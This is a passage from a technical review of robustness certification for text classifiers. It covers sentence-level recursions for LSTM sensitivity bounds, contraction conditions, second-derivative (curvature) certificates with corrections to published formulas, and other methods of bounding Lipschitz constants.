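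All the cells share their weights, so a training penalty on the last cell's matrix also affects the others. In one of Bouri and Saoud's BiLSTMs, the penalty lowers the sum of the matrix entries from 96.50 to 45.33. If the boxes $H$ and $C$ contain the states at every step, the same matrix is a valid bound for each cell separately. The effect on a whole sentence depends on how these one-step sensitivities multiply, which the sum of the entries does not determine.

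### A recursion for the whole sentence

The missing part is a bound on both states at every step. Let $\nu_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\kappa_t$ be vectors that limit, entry by entry, the changes in the word, the hidden state and the cell state. Let $K_v$, $K_h$ and $K_c$ bound the absolute derivatives of $c_t$ with respect to its three inputs, just as $M_v$, $M_h$ and $M_c$ do for $h_t$. The mean value theorem, applied to one cell at a time, gives

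$$
\begin{aligned}
\kappa_t &= K_v\nu_t + K_h\eta_{t-1} + K_c\kappa_{t-1},\\
\eta_t &= M_v\nu_t + M_h\eta_{t-1} + M_c\kappa_{t-1},
\end{aligned}
\qquad \eta_0=\kappa_0=0 .
$$

The second line is the paper's growth bound matrix. The first line is not part of that matrix, but Bouri and Saoud's algorithms compute bounds for $K_v$ and $K_h$ as intermediate results, and $K_c$ is a diagonal matrix of the largest forget-gate values.

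The verifier runs these two lines from the first word to the last. The boxes for each cell must contain the states of the original sentence and of every altered one. The verifier can update the boxes at each step with the ranges of $c_t$ and $h_t$, or it can use the same matrices throughout by taking limits that hold at every step, which are 1 for the hidden state and the cap for the cell state. For a BiLSTM, it also runs the two lines from the last word to the first. The final vectors $\eta$ from the two runs then replace the feature bounds $B_i$ in the margin inequality.

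As with the CNN, the verifier can tighten the word terms $K_v\nu_t$ and $M_v\nu_t$ by using, for each state coordinate, the largest weighted displacement of any actual substitute.

Unrolling the recursion makes the dependence on length visible. Stack the two state vectors into $s_t=(\kappa_t,\eta_t)$, and let $G_t$ contain the four blocks that act on the previous states and $E_t$ the two that act on the word. Then

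$$
s_N = \sum_{t=1}^{N} G_N G_{N-1}\cdots G_{t+1}\,E_t\,\nu_t .
$$

A change to word $t$ passes through $N-t$ matrices. If the state were a single number and every step multiplied the change by 0.9, a substitution 50 words before the end would keep about 0.5% of its initial effect. The combined effect of changes at all positions could never exceed 10 times the effect of one step, since $1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=10$. If every step instead multiplied the change by 1.1, an early change would grow by a factor of about $4\times10^{10}$ over 256 words (the maximum length for the question data), and the bound would be sound but too loose to be useful.

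The cell from the table illustrates how easily the second case arises. Its bounds form the matrix

$$
G=\begin{pmatrix}0.57&0.67\\0.42&0.65\end{pmatrix},
$$

with a long-run growth rate of about 1.14 per step if those bounds held throughout the sentence. At the point $v=0$, $h_{t-1}=0.2$, $c_{t-1}=0.6$ inside the same domain, the actual derivatives give a rate of 0.73. The looseness of each cell's bound can thus turn shrinking changes into growing ones, and the sentence length then compounds the error. POPQORN and Cert-RNN, two verifiers for recurrent networks, instead propagate bounds on the states' values.

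### Conditions under which an LSTM contracts

A recurrent network contracts if, given the same input, each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor $\lambda<1$. The effect of a substitution then fades after the altered word, and the accumulated bound stays below a fixed limit however long the sentence is.

Miller and Hardt give sufficient conditions for an LSTM. Write $\|U\|_\infty$ for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a recurrent matrix. The conditions are

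$$
\|U^{(I)}\|_\infty,\ \|U^{(o)}\|_\infty < 1-\bar f,\qquad
\|U^{(g)}\|_\infty \le \tfrac14(1-\bar f),\qquad
\|U^{(f)}\|_\infty < (1-\bar f)^2 .
$$

The proof follows the recursion above with one number for each state, the largest change in any coordinate. A difference in the old hidden state can reach the new states through any of the four gates. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4 and that of tanh at most 1, so the total gain along these routes is at most

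$$
\tfrac14\big(\|U^{(I)}\|_\infty+\bar c\,\|U^{(f)}\|_\infty+\|U^{(o)}\|_\infty\big)+\|U^{(g)}\|_\infty,
$$

where $\bar c=1/(1-\bar f)$ is the cap on the cell state. Under the conditions, each of the four terms is at most a quarter of $1-\bar f$, and three of them are strictly smaller. The old cell state contributes at most $\bar f$. The two gains therefore add up to less than 1, and neither new state can differ by as much as the larger of the two old differences. The forget condition contains a square because the cap on the cell state uses up one factor of $1-\bar f$.

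Miller and Hardt themselves call the conditions "fairly restrictive". For $\bar f=0.9$, the absolute values of each unit's recurrent forget-gate weights must add up to less than 0.01. With 64 hidden units, those absolute values must average less than 0.00016.

Control engineers have worked on a milder condition. They want a network that models a machine to return to its normal course after a disturbance, and they call the relevant property incremental input-to-state stability: the difference between two runs stays within a limit that depends on the difference in their inputs, plus a term for the initial states that fades with time. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, reduce a one-layer LSTM to a matrix with two rows, one for the Euclidean size of the change in the cell state and one for the hidden state:

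$$
G=\begin{pmatrix}\bar f & \alpha\\ \bar o\bar f & \bar o\alpha+u\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\alpha=\tfrac14\|U^{(f)}\|\,\bar c+\bar I\,\|U^{(g)}\|+\tfrac14\|U^{(I)}\|\,\bar g,\qquad
u=\tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|U^{(o)}\| .
$$

The bars mark the largest absolute values, and $\|U\|$ is now the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The LSTM is incrementally stable if the spectral radius of $G$, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. For this matrix the condition simplifies to

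$$
\bar o\,\alpha < (1-\bar f)(1-u).
$$

The left side measures how strongly the hidden state feeds back into memory, and the factor $1-\bar f$ on the right is the smallest fraction of memory that the cell forgets at each step.

Earlier work bounded the gates using a limit of 1 on the hidden state. Yoshihara and colleagues tighten this limit over repeated rounds. The gate limits cap the cell state at $\bar c=\bar I\bar g/(1-\bar f)$, which limits the hidden state to $\bar o\tanh(\bar c)$. With $\bar c=0.5$ and $\bar o=0.8$, for instance, the hidden state stays below 0.37. Using this smaller limit to bound the gates again gives smaller gate limits, and they prove that no round increases the spectral radius. The states have to start inside these limits, which they do if they start at zero.

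They use the result to bound the recovery time, the number of steps that an LSTM needs after a disturbance before its output is again close to normal. The same matrix can provide a bound for a sentence, because their paper also gives the vector $e$ that converts a change in the input into changes in the two states. Suppose that $\bar f=0.9$, $\bar o=0.8$, $\alpha=0.1$, $u=0.02$ and $e=(0.2,\,0.18)$. The condition holds, since 0.08 is less than 0.098, and the spectral radius is about 0.98. Summing the series for substitutions of Euclidean length at most 0.5 at every position gives

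$$
\|\Delta h_N\| \;\le\; 0.5\times\text{second entry of }(\mathrm{Id}-G)^{-1}e \;=\; 4.5
$$

for any number of words, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The margin over a rival can then fall by at most 4.5 times the Euclidean length of the difference between the two classes' final-layer weights. A BiLSTM needs one such term for each direction.

The two-row form ignores differences between units and can be far looser than the full recursion, but engineers can enforce it. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* gives conditions for multilayer LSTMs as inequalities on the weights, to use during training, and tests the approach on data from a brake-by-wire system. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) restates a spectral-radius condition that can be checked after training or imposed as a constraint.

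Word vectors make these conditions harder to satisfy than control-system inputs do. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) gives stability conditions for several recurrent designs, assuming that every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, which rescaling can arrange. But a text classifier has 300 such coordinates, and the allowed inputs form a 300-dimensional box. If the forget-gate weights on these coordinates average 0.05 in size, the worst point in the box gives a pre-activation of 15. The forget gate can then come within $3\times10^{-7}$ of 1, and the cap on the cell state exceeds three million. Most of the box contains no words, so a verifier for text would do better to maximize $\Theta^{(f)}v$ over the actual vocabulary. That maximum also covers every point on the straight line between two words, because $\Theta^{(f)}v$ is linear in $v$.

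### What contraction costs

A contracting network forgets its distant inputs, whether or not they matter for the task. Miller and Hardt compare the full network with one that starts from zero $k$ words before the end. If the word vectors have length at most $B$ and the state changes by at most $L$ times a change in the current word, the two final states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ when

$$
k \;\ge\; \log_{1/\lambda}\frac{LB}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon} .
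$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, $LB=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 66 words are enough. A BiLSTM with this factor in both directions would depend mainly on the first and last 66 words of a 512-word review, and very little on the 380 words between them. With $\lambda=0.99$ the formula gives 917 words, so the guarantee no longer implies any forgetting within a review. The cap on the accumulated effect, however, rises from 10 to 100 times the effect of one step.

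To measure how much the contraction conditions reduce accuracy, Miller and Hardt trained LSTMs without constraints and then retrained them with the conditions imposed, rescaling the rows of the weight matrices after each update. They kept the training settings that suited the unconstrained networks.

| Task and measure | Unconstrained | Contracting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next chord in Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 |
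| Labelling the words of airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Predicting the next character, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The loss is small or absent on the first two tasks and clear on the two language-modelling tasks. None of the four is whole-text classification, where the loss could be smaller because a few strongly worded phrases may be enough to determine the class. The paper notes that weaker conditions might close part of the gap.

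A second experiment suggests that differences between an ordinary LSTM's states shrink more than its weights guarantee. Miller and Hardt fed real text to the unconstrained language models and used gradient ascent to search for pairs of states that stay far apart. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together after about 80 steps in the character model and about 100 in the word model. The search may have missed a worse pair, as an attack can. Still, the result suggests that much of the growth in a recursive bound comes from the bounding method, and that a tighter method could certify some networks that fail the published conditions.

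### The linear S4 cell

Bouri and Saoud also treat S4, a state space model that replaces the gates with a linear update:

$$
h_t=\tilde A h_{t-1}+\tilde B v_t,\qquad y_t=\tilde C h_t+\tilde D v_t .
$$

The derivative of $y_t$ is $\tilde C\tilde B+\tilde D$ with respect to the current word and $\tilde C\tilde A$ with respect to the previous state. The growth bound matrix consists of the absolute values of these derivatives. Because they are constant, the bound is exact and requires no intervals or assumptions about the domain.

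It still describes only one step. Over a sentence, the change in the last output is

$$
\Delta y_N = \tilde D\,\Delta v_N + \sum_{t=1}^{N}\tilde C\tilde A^{\,N-t}\tilde B\,\Delta v_t .
$$

Here the order of operations matters. A verifier can multiply the matrices first and take absolute values at the end, which gives the exact worst case for one S4 layer when the coordinates can move independently. Taking absolute values at every step can destroy the bound. For example, the matrix

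$$
\tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.6\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}
$$

rotates the state and shrinks it by a factor of 0.85 each time, so after 256 steps almost nothing of a change remains. With absolute values in place of its entries, the growth rate is 1.2, and the same 256 steps multiply the change by up to $2\times10^{20}$.

There is no such simple remedy for an LSTM, because its derivatives vary between steps and between sentences. A verifier can multiply ranges of signed derivatives before taking absolute values, but the ranges widen with each multiplication. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can bound several steps of a recurrent network together, which preserves some of the cancellation.

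## Adding second derivatives: when a curvature bound helps

A growth bound matrix bounds the network's slopes over the whole domain, so a certificate based on it must allow for the steepest slopes at every step of a substitution. The network may be much flatter at the original sentence, where ordinary backpropagation computes the slopes exactly. A certificate can use those exact slopes only if bounds on the second derivatives limit how fast the slopes change as the words change.

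### The tensor and its Taylor argument

For a network $F$ with $n_x$ inputs and $n_y$ outputs, Bouri and colleagues call a three-index array $\mathcal T$ a smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) on a domain $X$ if

$$
\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le \mathcal T_{ijk}\quad\text{for every } x\in X \text{ and all } i,j,k .
$$

For a fixed output $i$, the second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian. Its diagonal entries measure how the slope in one coordinate changes as that coordinate moves, and the other entries measure interactions between coordinates. If coordinate $j$ belongs to one word and $k$ to another, $\mathcal T_{ijk}$ limits how much replacing one word can change the effect of replacing the other.

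Suppose that $F$ is twice continuously differentiable and that the straight line from $x$ to $x'=x+\delta$ lies in $X$. By Taylor's theorem, some point $\xi$ on that line satisfies

$$
F_i(x') = F_i(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\,\delta_j + \frac12\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(\xi)\,\delta_j\delta_k .
$$

The tensor limits the last sum. Bouri and colleagues limit the middle sum with the growth bound matrix $M$, which gives their Proposition 1:

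$$
|F_i(x')-F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac12\sum_{j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .
$$

The inequality is true, but the first sum on the right is already a sound bound by the mean value theorem. The second sum is never negative, so Proposition 1 cannot be tighter than the first-order bound for any network, although Bouri and colleagues present the method as giving tighter certificates. The method loses its advantage when the proof replaces the known gradient at $x$ with the worst gradient in the whole domain.

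Bouri and colleagues also argue that curvature matters against attacks that search for combinations of replacements, because interactions between words appear in the Hessian. But the first-order bound also covers every combination, since $x'$ can be the sentence with all its words changed. A training penalty on $\mathcal T$ may still produce a network that is harder to fool, but that network's certificate is at least as strong without the curvature term.

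### Using the gradient at the input

The repair is to keep the actual gradient. With $g_{ij}=\partial F_i/\partial x_j(x)$,

$$
|F_i(x')-F_i(x)| \;\le\; \Big|\sum_j g_{ij}\,\delta_j\Big| + \frac12\sum_{j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .
$$

This bound and the first-order bound are both sound, so the verifier can compute both and use the smaller.

For example, the input to $\tanh(x)$ might start at $x=2$ and move by up to 0.5 in either direction. The slope of tanh is 0.071 at 2 and at most 1 anywhere, and its second derivative is at most 0.770 in absolute value.

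| Method | Calculation | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| First-order bound | $1\times0.5$ | 0.50 |
| Proposition 1 | $0.50+\tfrac12\times0.770\times0.5^2$ | 0.596 |
| Repaired bound | $0.071\times0.5+\tfrac12\times0.770\times0.5^2$ | 0.132 |
| True worst case | $\tanh(2)-\tanh(1.5)$ | 0.059 |

Much of the improvement comes from replacing a global slope with a local one, which a verifier can do without second derivatives. Between 1.5 and 2.5 the slope of tanh is at most 0.181, so a local first-order bound gives 0.090. The second derivative is at most 0.327 on the same interval, and the repaired bound gives 0.076, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one than in the table.

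For a function of one variable with slope limit $M$, curvature limit $T$ and slope $g$ at the input, the repaired bound is tighter when

$$
|\delta| < \frac{2(M-|g|)}{T} .
$$

With global bounds on the slope and curvature of tanh, the curvature bound is tighter than the slope bound at an input of 2 if the input changes by less than 2.41. At zero, the slope of tanh is already at its maximum of 1, so the curvature term never helps there.

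At a distance $s$ from the input, the slope is at most the smaller of $M$ and $|g|+Ts$. Integrating this smaller limit along the path gives a combined bound that is never worse than the bound from either limit alone. For tanh at an input of 2 and a change of 2, the first-order bound is 2.00, the repaired bound is 1.68 and the combined bound is 1.44.

### What curvature adds to the margin

The endpoint values of a single tanh unit give its exact range, so a verifier does not need curvature there. Curvature is more useful when several features move together, because the gradient of the margin accounts for cancellations between their effects that separate bounds on each feature leave out.

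Suppose that two features depend on the same coordinate $x$ and the margin is $\tanh(x+0.2)-\tanh(x)+0.1$. At $x=0$ it is 0.297. Let $x$ move by up to 0.3. The exact range of the first feature allows the margin to fall by 0.297, and that of the second allows another 0.291. Their sum of 0.588 exceeds the margin, so the certificate fails. The two slopes at $x=0$ are 0.961 and 1, however, so the slope of the margin is only $-0.039$. The repaired bound is

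$$
0.039\times0.3+\tfrac12\times(0.770+0.770)\times0.3^2 = 0.081 ,
$$

which leaves a margin of at least 0.216 and certifies the prediction. The true worst fall is 0.027.

For a network with a linear final layer, the corresponding certificate requires

$$
m_r(x)+\sum_j\frac{\partial m_r}{\partial x_j}(x)\,\delta_j-\frac12\sum_i|a_{y,i}-a_{r,i}|\sum_{j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| \;>\;0
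$$

for every rival $r$ and every allowed $\delta$. The gradient term splits into one sum per word, so the verifier finds its exact worst case by choosing the most harmful substitute at each position separately. The curvature term contains pairs of words and does not split this way. A simple sound choice is to use the largest $|\delta_j|$ among the substitutes for each coordinate.

### The second derivatives of an LSTM cell

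Unlike Proposition 1, the repaired bound depends on a correct tensor. For the LSTM, Bouri and colleagues' printed formulas have omissions that matter.

Fix one unit of the hidden state and drop the time index, so that $h=\sigma(T_o)\tanh(c)$. Write $\partial_j$ for the derivative with respect to input $j$, and $w_j$ for the output gate's weight on that input. This weight comes from $\Theta^{(o)}$ if $j$ is a word coordinate, comes from $U^{(o)}$ if $j$ is a previous hidden coordinate, and is zero if $j$ is a previous cell coordinate. Differentiating twice gives

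$$
\begin{aligned}
\partial_j\partial_k h ={}& w_jw_k\,\sigma''(T_o)\tanh(c) + \sigma'(T_o)\tanh'(c)\,\big(w_j\,\partial_k c+w_k\,\partial_j c\big)\\
&+\sigma(T_o)\tanh''(c)\,\partial_j c\,\partial_k c+\sigma(T_o)\tanh'(c)\,\partial_j\partial_k c .
\end{aligned}
$$

With $c=f\,c_{\text{old}}+I\,g$, the last factor is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\partial_j\partial_k c ={}& c_{\text{old}}\,\partial_j\partial_k f+\partial_j f\,\partial_k c_{\text{old}}+\partial_k f\,\partial_j c_{\text{old}}\\
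&+g\,\partial_j\partial_k I+\partial_j I\,\partial_k g+\partial_k I\,\partial_j g+I\,\partial_j\partial_k g .
\end{aligned}
$$

Bouri and colleagues give the correct general formula for $h$ in their appendix, but their formula for $c$ omits the two terms that multiply a derivative of the forget gate by a derivative of the old cell state. They lose further terms when they split the tensor into six blocks according to the type of each input.

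| Types of the two inputs | Terms missing from the printed block |
|---|---|
| Word and word | none |
| Hidden and hidden | none |
| Cell and cell | none |
| Word and hidden | $w_jw_k\,\sigma''(T_o)\tanh(c)$ |
| Word and cell | the output-gate cross term and the forget-gate cross term |
| Hidden and cell | the output-gate cross term and the forget-gate cross term |

The word-hidden block also has a word weight $\Theta^{(o)}$ in one place where the general formula requires the recurrent weight $U^{(o)}$.

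The effect on the word-hidden block appears in a cell with one unit and one word coordinate, where only the output gate has nonzero weights and $T_o=v+h_{\text{old}}$. The new cell state $c$ does not depend on $v$ or $h_{\text{old}}$, so every term in the printed block is zero. The true second derivative is $\sigma''(v+h_{\text{old}})\tanh(c)$, which has absolute value 0.093 when $v+h_{\text{old}}=1.3$ and $c=2$.

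For the word-cell block, the printed LSTM tensor is not sound. A counterexample is a one-unit cell with $T_f=T_o=v$ and a cell gate fixed at zero, so that $h=\sigma(v)\tanh(\sigma(v)\,c_{\text{old}})$, where $v$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ both lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. At the centre of this domain, the second derivative of $h$ with respect to $v$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ is 0.25, but the printed formulas give at most 0.033, even with the widest ranges the paper lists for the activation functions.

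The bound on the same cell's output is also wrong. If $v$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ both rise from 0 to 0.1, $h$ rises by 0.0275. With activation ranges computed on this domain, the repaired bound limits the rise to 0.0252 when it uses the printed blocks, and to 0.0278 when the missing terms are restored. Proposition 1 is unaffected because its first-order term is enough by itself when $M$ is sound. A certificate that covers changes to only the last word, with the earlier states fixed, is also unaffected in the forward direction because it uses only the word-word block.

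Bouri and Saoud published code for the first-order method. The 2026 paper does not link to code for the tensor, so readers cannot tell whether the program that produced its results has the same omissions. An implementation that evaluated the general formula for $h$ with the corrected formula for $c$ would avoid them.

Bouri and colleagues print limits for the second derivatives of the activation functions that are too large by a factor of $\sqrt3$, which is a safe error. They allow $\sigma''$ to reach 1/6 and $\tanh''$ to reach 4/3. With $s=\sigma(z)$, the second derivative of $\sigma$ is $s(1-s)(1-2s)$. It is largest in size when $s(1-s)=1/6$, where the remaining factor is $\pm1/\sqrt3$, so the exact maximum is $1/(6\sqrt3)\approx0.096$. For tanh the exact maximum is $4/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.770$, which the CNN formula in the same paper uses.

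### Why max-pooling breaks the repaired bound

Taylor's theorem requires a smooth function, and max-pooling is not smooth where the maximum switches from one window to another. For example, suppose two windows each contain one number and the pooled feature is $\max(\tanh v_1,\tanh v_2)$. At $(0,-0.1)$ the first window has the larger value, so the gradient is 1 for $v_1$ and 0 for $v_2$. If $v_2$ rises by 1, the gradient term in the repaired bound is zero, and the curvature term limits the change to $\tfrac12\times0.770\times1^2=0.385$. But the second window now has the larger value, so the feature rises from 0 to $\tanh(0.9)=0.716$, which exceeds the bound.

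When the winner changes, the slope for $v_2$ jumps from 0 to nearly 1. Second derivatives do not capture this jump, because they do not exist at that point and stay moderate on both sides. In their proof, Bouri and colleagues assume a neighbourhood in which one window keeps winning, then take the maximum over all possible winners. This bounds the second derivatives wherever they exist, but not the jumps in slope.

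A verifier can avoid the problem by bounding each window before pooling. If window $t$ has output $u_t$ and cannot change by more than $B_t$, the pooled feature stays between $\max_t(u_t-B_t)$ and $\max_t(u_t+B_t)$. In the example, the first window doesn't change and the second rises by at most 1, so the feature is at most 0.900. This bound is sound but doesn't use curvature. For a single tanh window, the values at the two ends of the pre-activation interval give the exact output range, which lowers the upper bound to 0.716 here.

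A curvature bound remains useful in a max-pooling network if, for each filter, the same window provably gives the maximum output for every allowed sentence. The verifier can check this by comparing that window's lowest possible output with the highest possible outputs of the others. If every filter passes, pooling only selects a fixed window for each filter, and the margin is smooth throughout the region. Long reviews with many substitutions will often fail the check, because each filter's maximum is taken over hundreds of windows.

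Average pooling is smooth for every input, so the repaired bound applies directly. However, switching from max pooling to average pooling changes the classifier and requires retraining. One strongly worded phrase can determine a maximum but has little effect on an average over 500 windows.

Bouri and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty, writing that the vanishing Hessian of a ReLU network with max-pooling limits the benefit of their method unless smooth activations replace ReLU and average pooling replaces max-pooling. Their own experiments keep max-pooling. For a ReLU network like the CNN of Bouri and Saoud, the repaired bound would also be unsound if it used zero as the curvature limit. At $-0.1$, ReLU has zero slope and zero second derivative, so the bound on the output's change would be zero, yet raising the input by 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.9.

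Their other caveat is that a curvature penalty has no effect on linear models, because their Hessian is zero. Linear models are the best possible case for certification, since the gradient at the input gives the exact change in the output.

### The size of the tensor

For an LSTM cell with 64 hidden units and 428 inputs, the tensor has $64\times428^2$ entries, or about 11.7 million. The growth bound matrix has 27,392. Symmetry in $j$ and $k$ halves the number of distinct entries in the tensor. A bidirectional LSTM needs one tensor for each direction.

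A certificate can avoid storing these entries because each hidden unit depends on its 428 inputs only through five numbers: the four gate pre-activations and its own previous cell state. A function of five numbers has 15 distinct second derivatives, so all 64 units have 960. Let $Q_{ab}$ bound the size of the second derivative with respect to numbers $a$ and $b$, and let $\rho_a$ bound the change in number $a$. The curvature term for that unit is then at most $\tfrac12\sum_{a,b}Q_{ab}\,\rho_a\rho_b$. The bounds $\rho_a$ come from the gate weights and the word displacements, as in the first-order calculation.

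The CNN tensor is far too large to store. For 512-word film reviews, it has about 9 trillion entries. It is usable only because it factorises:

$$
\mathcal T_{ijk}=\frac{4}{3\sqrt3}\,M_{ij}M_{ik},\qquad
\frac12\sum_{j,k}\mathcal T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|=\frac{2}{3\sqrt3}\Big(\sum_jM_{ij}|\delta_j|\Big)^2 .
$$

The curvature term is a fixed multiple of the square of the first-order bound, so the tensor adds no information about the network beyond $M$. The sum of the tensor's entries, which Bouri and colleagues penalise in training, is also a multiple of the sum of the squared row sums of $M$. The penalty is therefore largest for the filters with the largest row sums.

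Bouri and colleagues note that the formula for each entry does not depend on sentence length, but the sum over all pairs of coordinates grows with the square of the length. In the earlier four-word example, with tanh in place of ReLU, the first-order sum is 0.30 and the curvature term is 0.035. Bounding one window at a time reduces them to 0.12 and 0.006. For a 200-word review with a window width of 5 and equal weights, it reduces the curvature term by a factor of $40^2=1{,}600$.

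### Earlier curvature certificates

Researchers had already built certificates from curvature for image classifiers, and their versions use the gradient at the input. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, limit the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian, which measure its curvature in different directions. Their limits are a negative number $\mu$ from below and a positive number $K$ from above. They look for the nearest point at which the margin $m$ falls to zero, measured by Euclidean distance from the image $x_0$. Finding it directly is hard, so they minimise

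$$
\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta\,m(x)
$$

for a fixed number $\eta$. The minimum is never larger than half the squared distance to the boundary, so it gives a sound certificate. The squared distance has curvature 1 in every direction, which makes the whole expression convex when $\eta$ lies between $-1/K$ and $-1/\mu$. The search for its minimum then cannot get stuck at a false one. If the margin is zero at the point found with the best $\eta$, that point is provably the nearest one on the boundary.

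An eigenvalue bound accounts for cancellation between positive and negative Hessian entries, while the tensor bound ignores it by summing absolute values. For example, the Hessian with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalues $\pm\sqrt2$. For $\delta=(1,1)$, the quadratic form $\delta^\top H\delta$ is 2, the eigenvalue bound is about 2.83, and the tensor bound is 4. However, the tensor distinguishes between coordinates, which helps if substitutions change only a few of them.

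Singla and Feizi compared their method with CROWN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, on handwritten digits. The table gives the mean certified distance for sigmoid networks.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
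| 4 | ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

For ordinary networks with three or four layers, the curvature bound is so loose that CROWN certifies much larger distances. After training with a penalty on the bound, the curvature certificate is more than twice as large as CROWN's, and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. Singla and Feizi computed certificates for 150 correctly classified images. By default, they considered only the class with the second-highest score, so these distances do not cover the other classes.

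They also tried local curvature bounds. For an ordinary two-layer network, these raised the mean distance from 0.501 to 0.585. The improvement was small after curvature-penalised training, and a simple local version brought no significant gain for deeper networks. Their main method does not cover ReLU networks, but for two-layer ReLU networks they separately construct a quadratic function that is provably below the margin.

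Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the numerical search with a formula. If the margin is $m$, its gradient has length $g$ and its slope changes at a rate of at most $K$, no change shorter than

$$
\varepsilon=\frac{-g+\sqrt{g^2+2Km}}{K}
$$

can bring the margin to zero. The smallest such value over all rivals is the certified distance. For the one-variable margin $\tanh(x)-0.5$ at $x=2$, the global slope limit certifies a distance of 0.46 and this formula certifies 1.01, while the boundary is 1.45 away.

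They also tighten the slope limit by fixing one end of each comparison at the input, and call the resulting limit an anchored Lipschitz constant. For tanh at 2, this constant is about 0.58 instead of 1, which increases the first-order certificate to 0.80. In their tests on networks of different depths, anchoring significantly reduced the bounds on both slope and curvature.

Entesari and colleagues compared their method with one that trains and certifies through Lipschitz constants, using small colour photographs. For a six-layer network and a Euclidean distance of 0.14, certified accuracy was 52.1% with their method and 42.7% with the other. Each method trained its own network, so the difference may not be due to the certificate alone. When they added the curvature penalty to a network whose layers already have Lipschitz constant 1, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6%, but ordinary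 accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2%.

Their method can also prove that a misclassified point exists within a given distance. For one network, these proofs helped show that the true share of robust, correctly classified images lay between 47.16% and 49.74%. The same proof would establish less for text, since the misclassified point might not correspond to any word.

Their rule for composing functions could extend a curvature certificate from one LSTM cell to a whole sentence. If an inner function has slope limit $L_1$ and curvature limit $K_1$, and an outer function has limits $L_2$ and $K_2$, then the curvature of the composition is at most

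$$
L_2K_1+K_2L_1^2 .
$$

The outer function's slope passes on the inner curvature, and its own curvature acts on changes that the inner function has already enlarged. In an LSTM, let each cell multiply differences in the state by at most $\lambda$, respond to its own word with a slope of at most 1, and have curvature at most $K$. If $S_t$ and $C_t$ limit the slope and curvature of the state after word $t$, the rule gives

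$$
S_t=\lambda S_{t-1}+1,\qquad C_t=\lambda C_{t-1}+K(1+S_{t-1})^2 .
$$

For $\lambda=0.9$, the slope limit stays within the earlier cap of 10, but the curvature limit can reach 1,210 times that of one cell. For $\lambda$ above 1, the curvature limit grows roughly as the square of the slope limit, so it becomes useless at shorter sentence lengths than the slope limit does.

This growth does not affect the gradient at the original sentence, because backpropagation computes that gradient exactly through all the cells. The growth affects only the curvature term, and halving every displacement divides that term by four. A repaired certificate for an LSTM is therefore most likely to succeed on short texts or against attackers who may change only a few words.

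## Tightening a sensitivity bound: other ways to compute Lipschitz constants

When a sensitivity certificate fails, either some substitution changes the label or the bound is too loose to rule that out. Researchers in image classification and control systems have developed several ways to bound a network's sensitivity more tightly, and some of them could replace or sharpen a growth bound matrix.

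### Measuring how loose a bound is

A certificate gives a lower bound on a classifier's true robustness, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that no certificate can cover a distance larger than the distance to the nearest misclassified input. If a verifier certifies a review against any 2 word substitutions, and the best attack needs 6 to change the predicted class, the classifier withstands at least 2 substitutions and at most 5 on that review.

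A sound method gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For any pair of inputs, the change in output divided by the change in input gives a lower bound. If the method gives 1.3 and the largest ratio found is 1.0, the method's value is at most 30% too large.

A wide gap between the certified and attack results can come from a loose bound or a weak attack. If the set of altered texts is small enough, an exhaustive check can show which. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, did this for a news-topic classifier and all single-character edits. Their certificate covered 38.80% of the test texts, and 62.20% survived an attack. The exhaustive check showed that 62.07% were safe, so nearly the whole gap came from the bound.

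### One function, several bounds

A sensitivity bound can be loose for three main reasons. The method may take absolute values too early, which discards effects that would cancel. It may allow for inputs far from the one it is certifying. Or it may bound each layer using the input that is worst for that layer, although no single input is worst for all of them.

A function of two inputs shows all three:

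$$
f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.1x_1-0.1x_2).
$$

If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1, the gradient is $(s_1+s_2,\;s_1-s_2)$. It is longest when both slopes are 1, so the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is 2.

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 14.2 |
| Absolute weights, added over all paths | 2.83 |
| Signed range for each derivative | 2.24 |
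| Semidefinite program | 2.00 |
| Signed ranges, only within 0.5 of the point (1, 2) | 1.41 |

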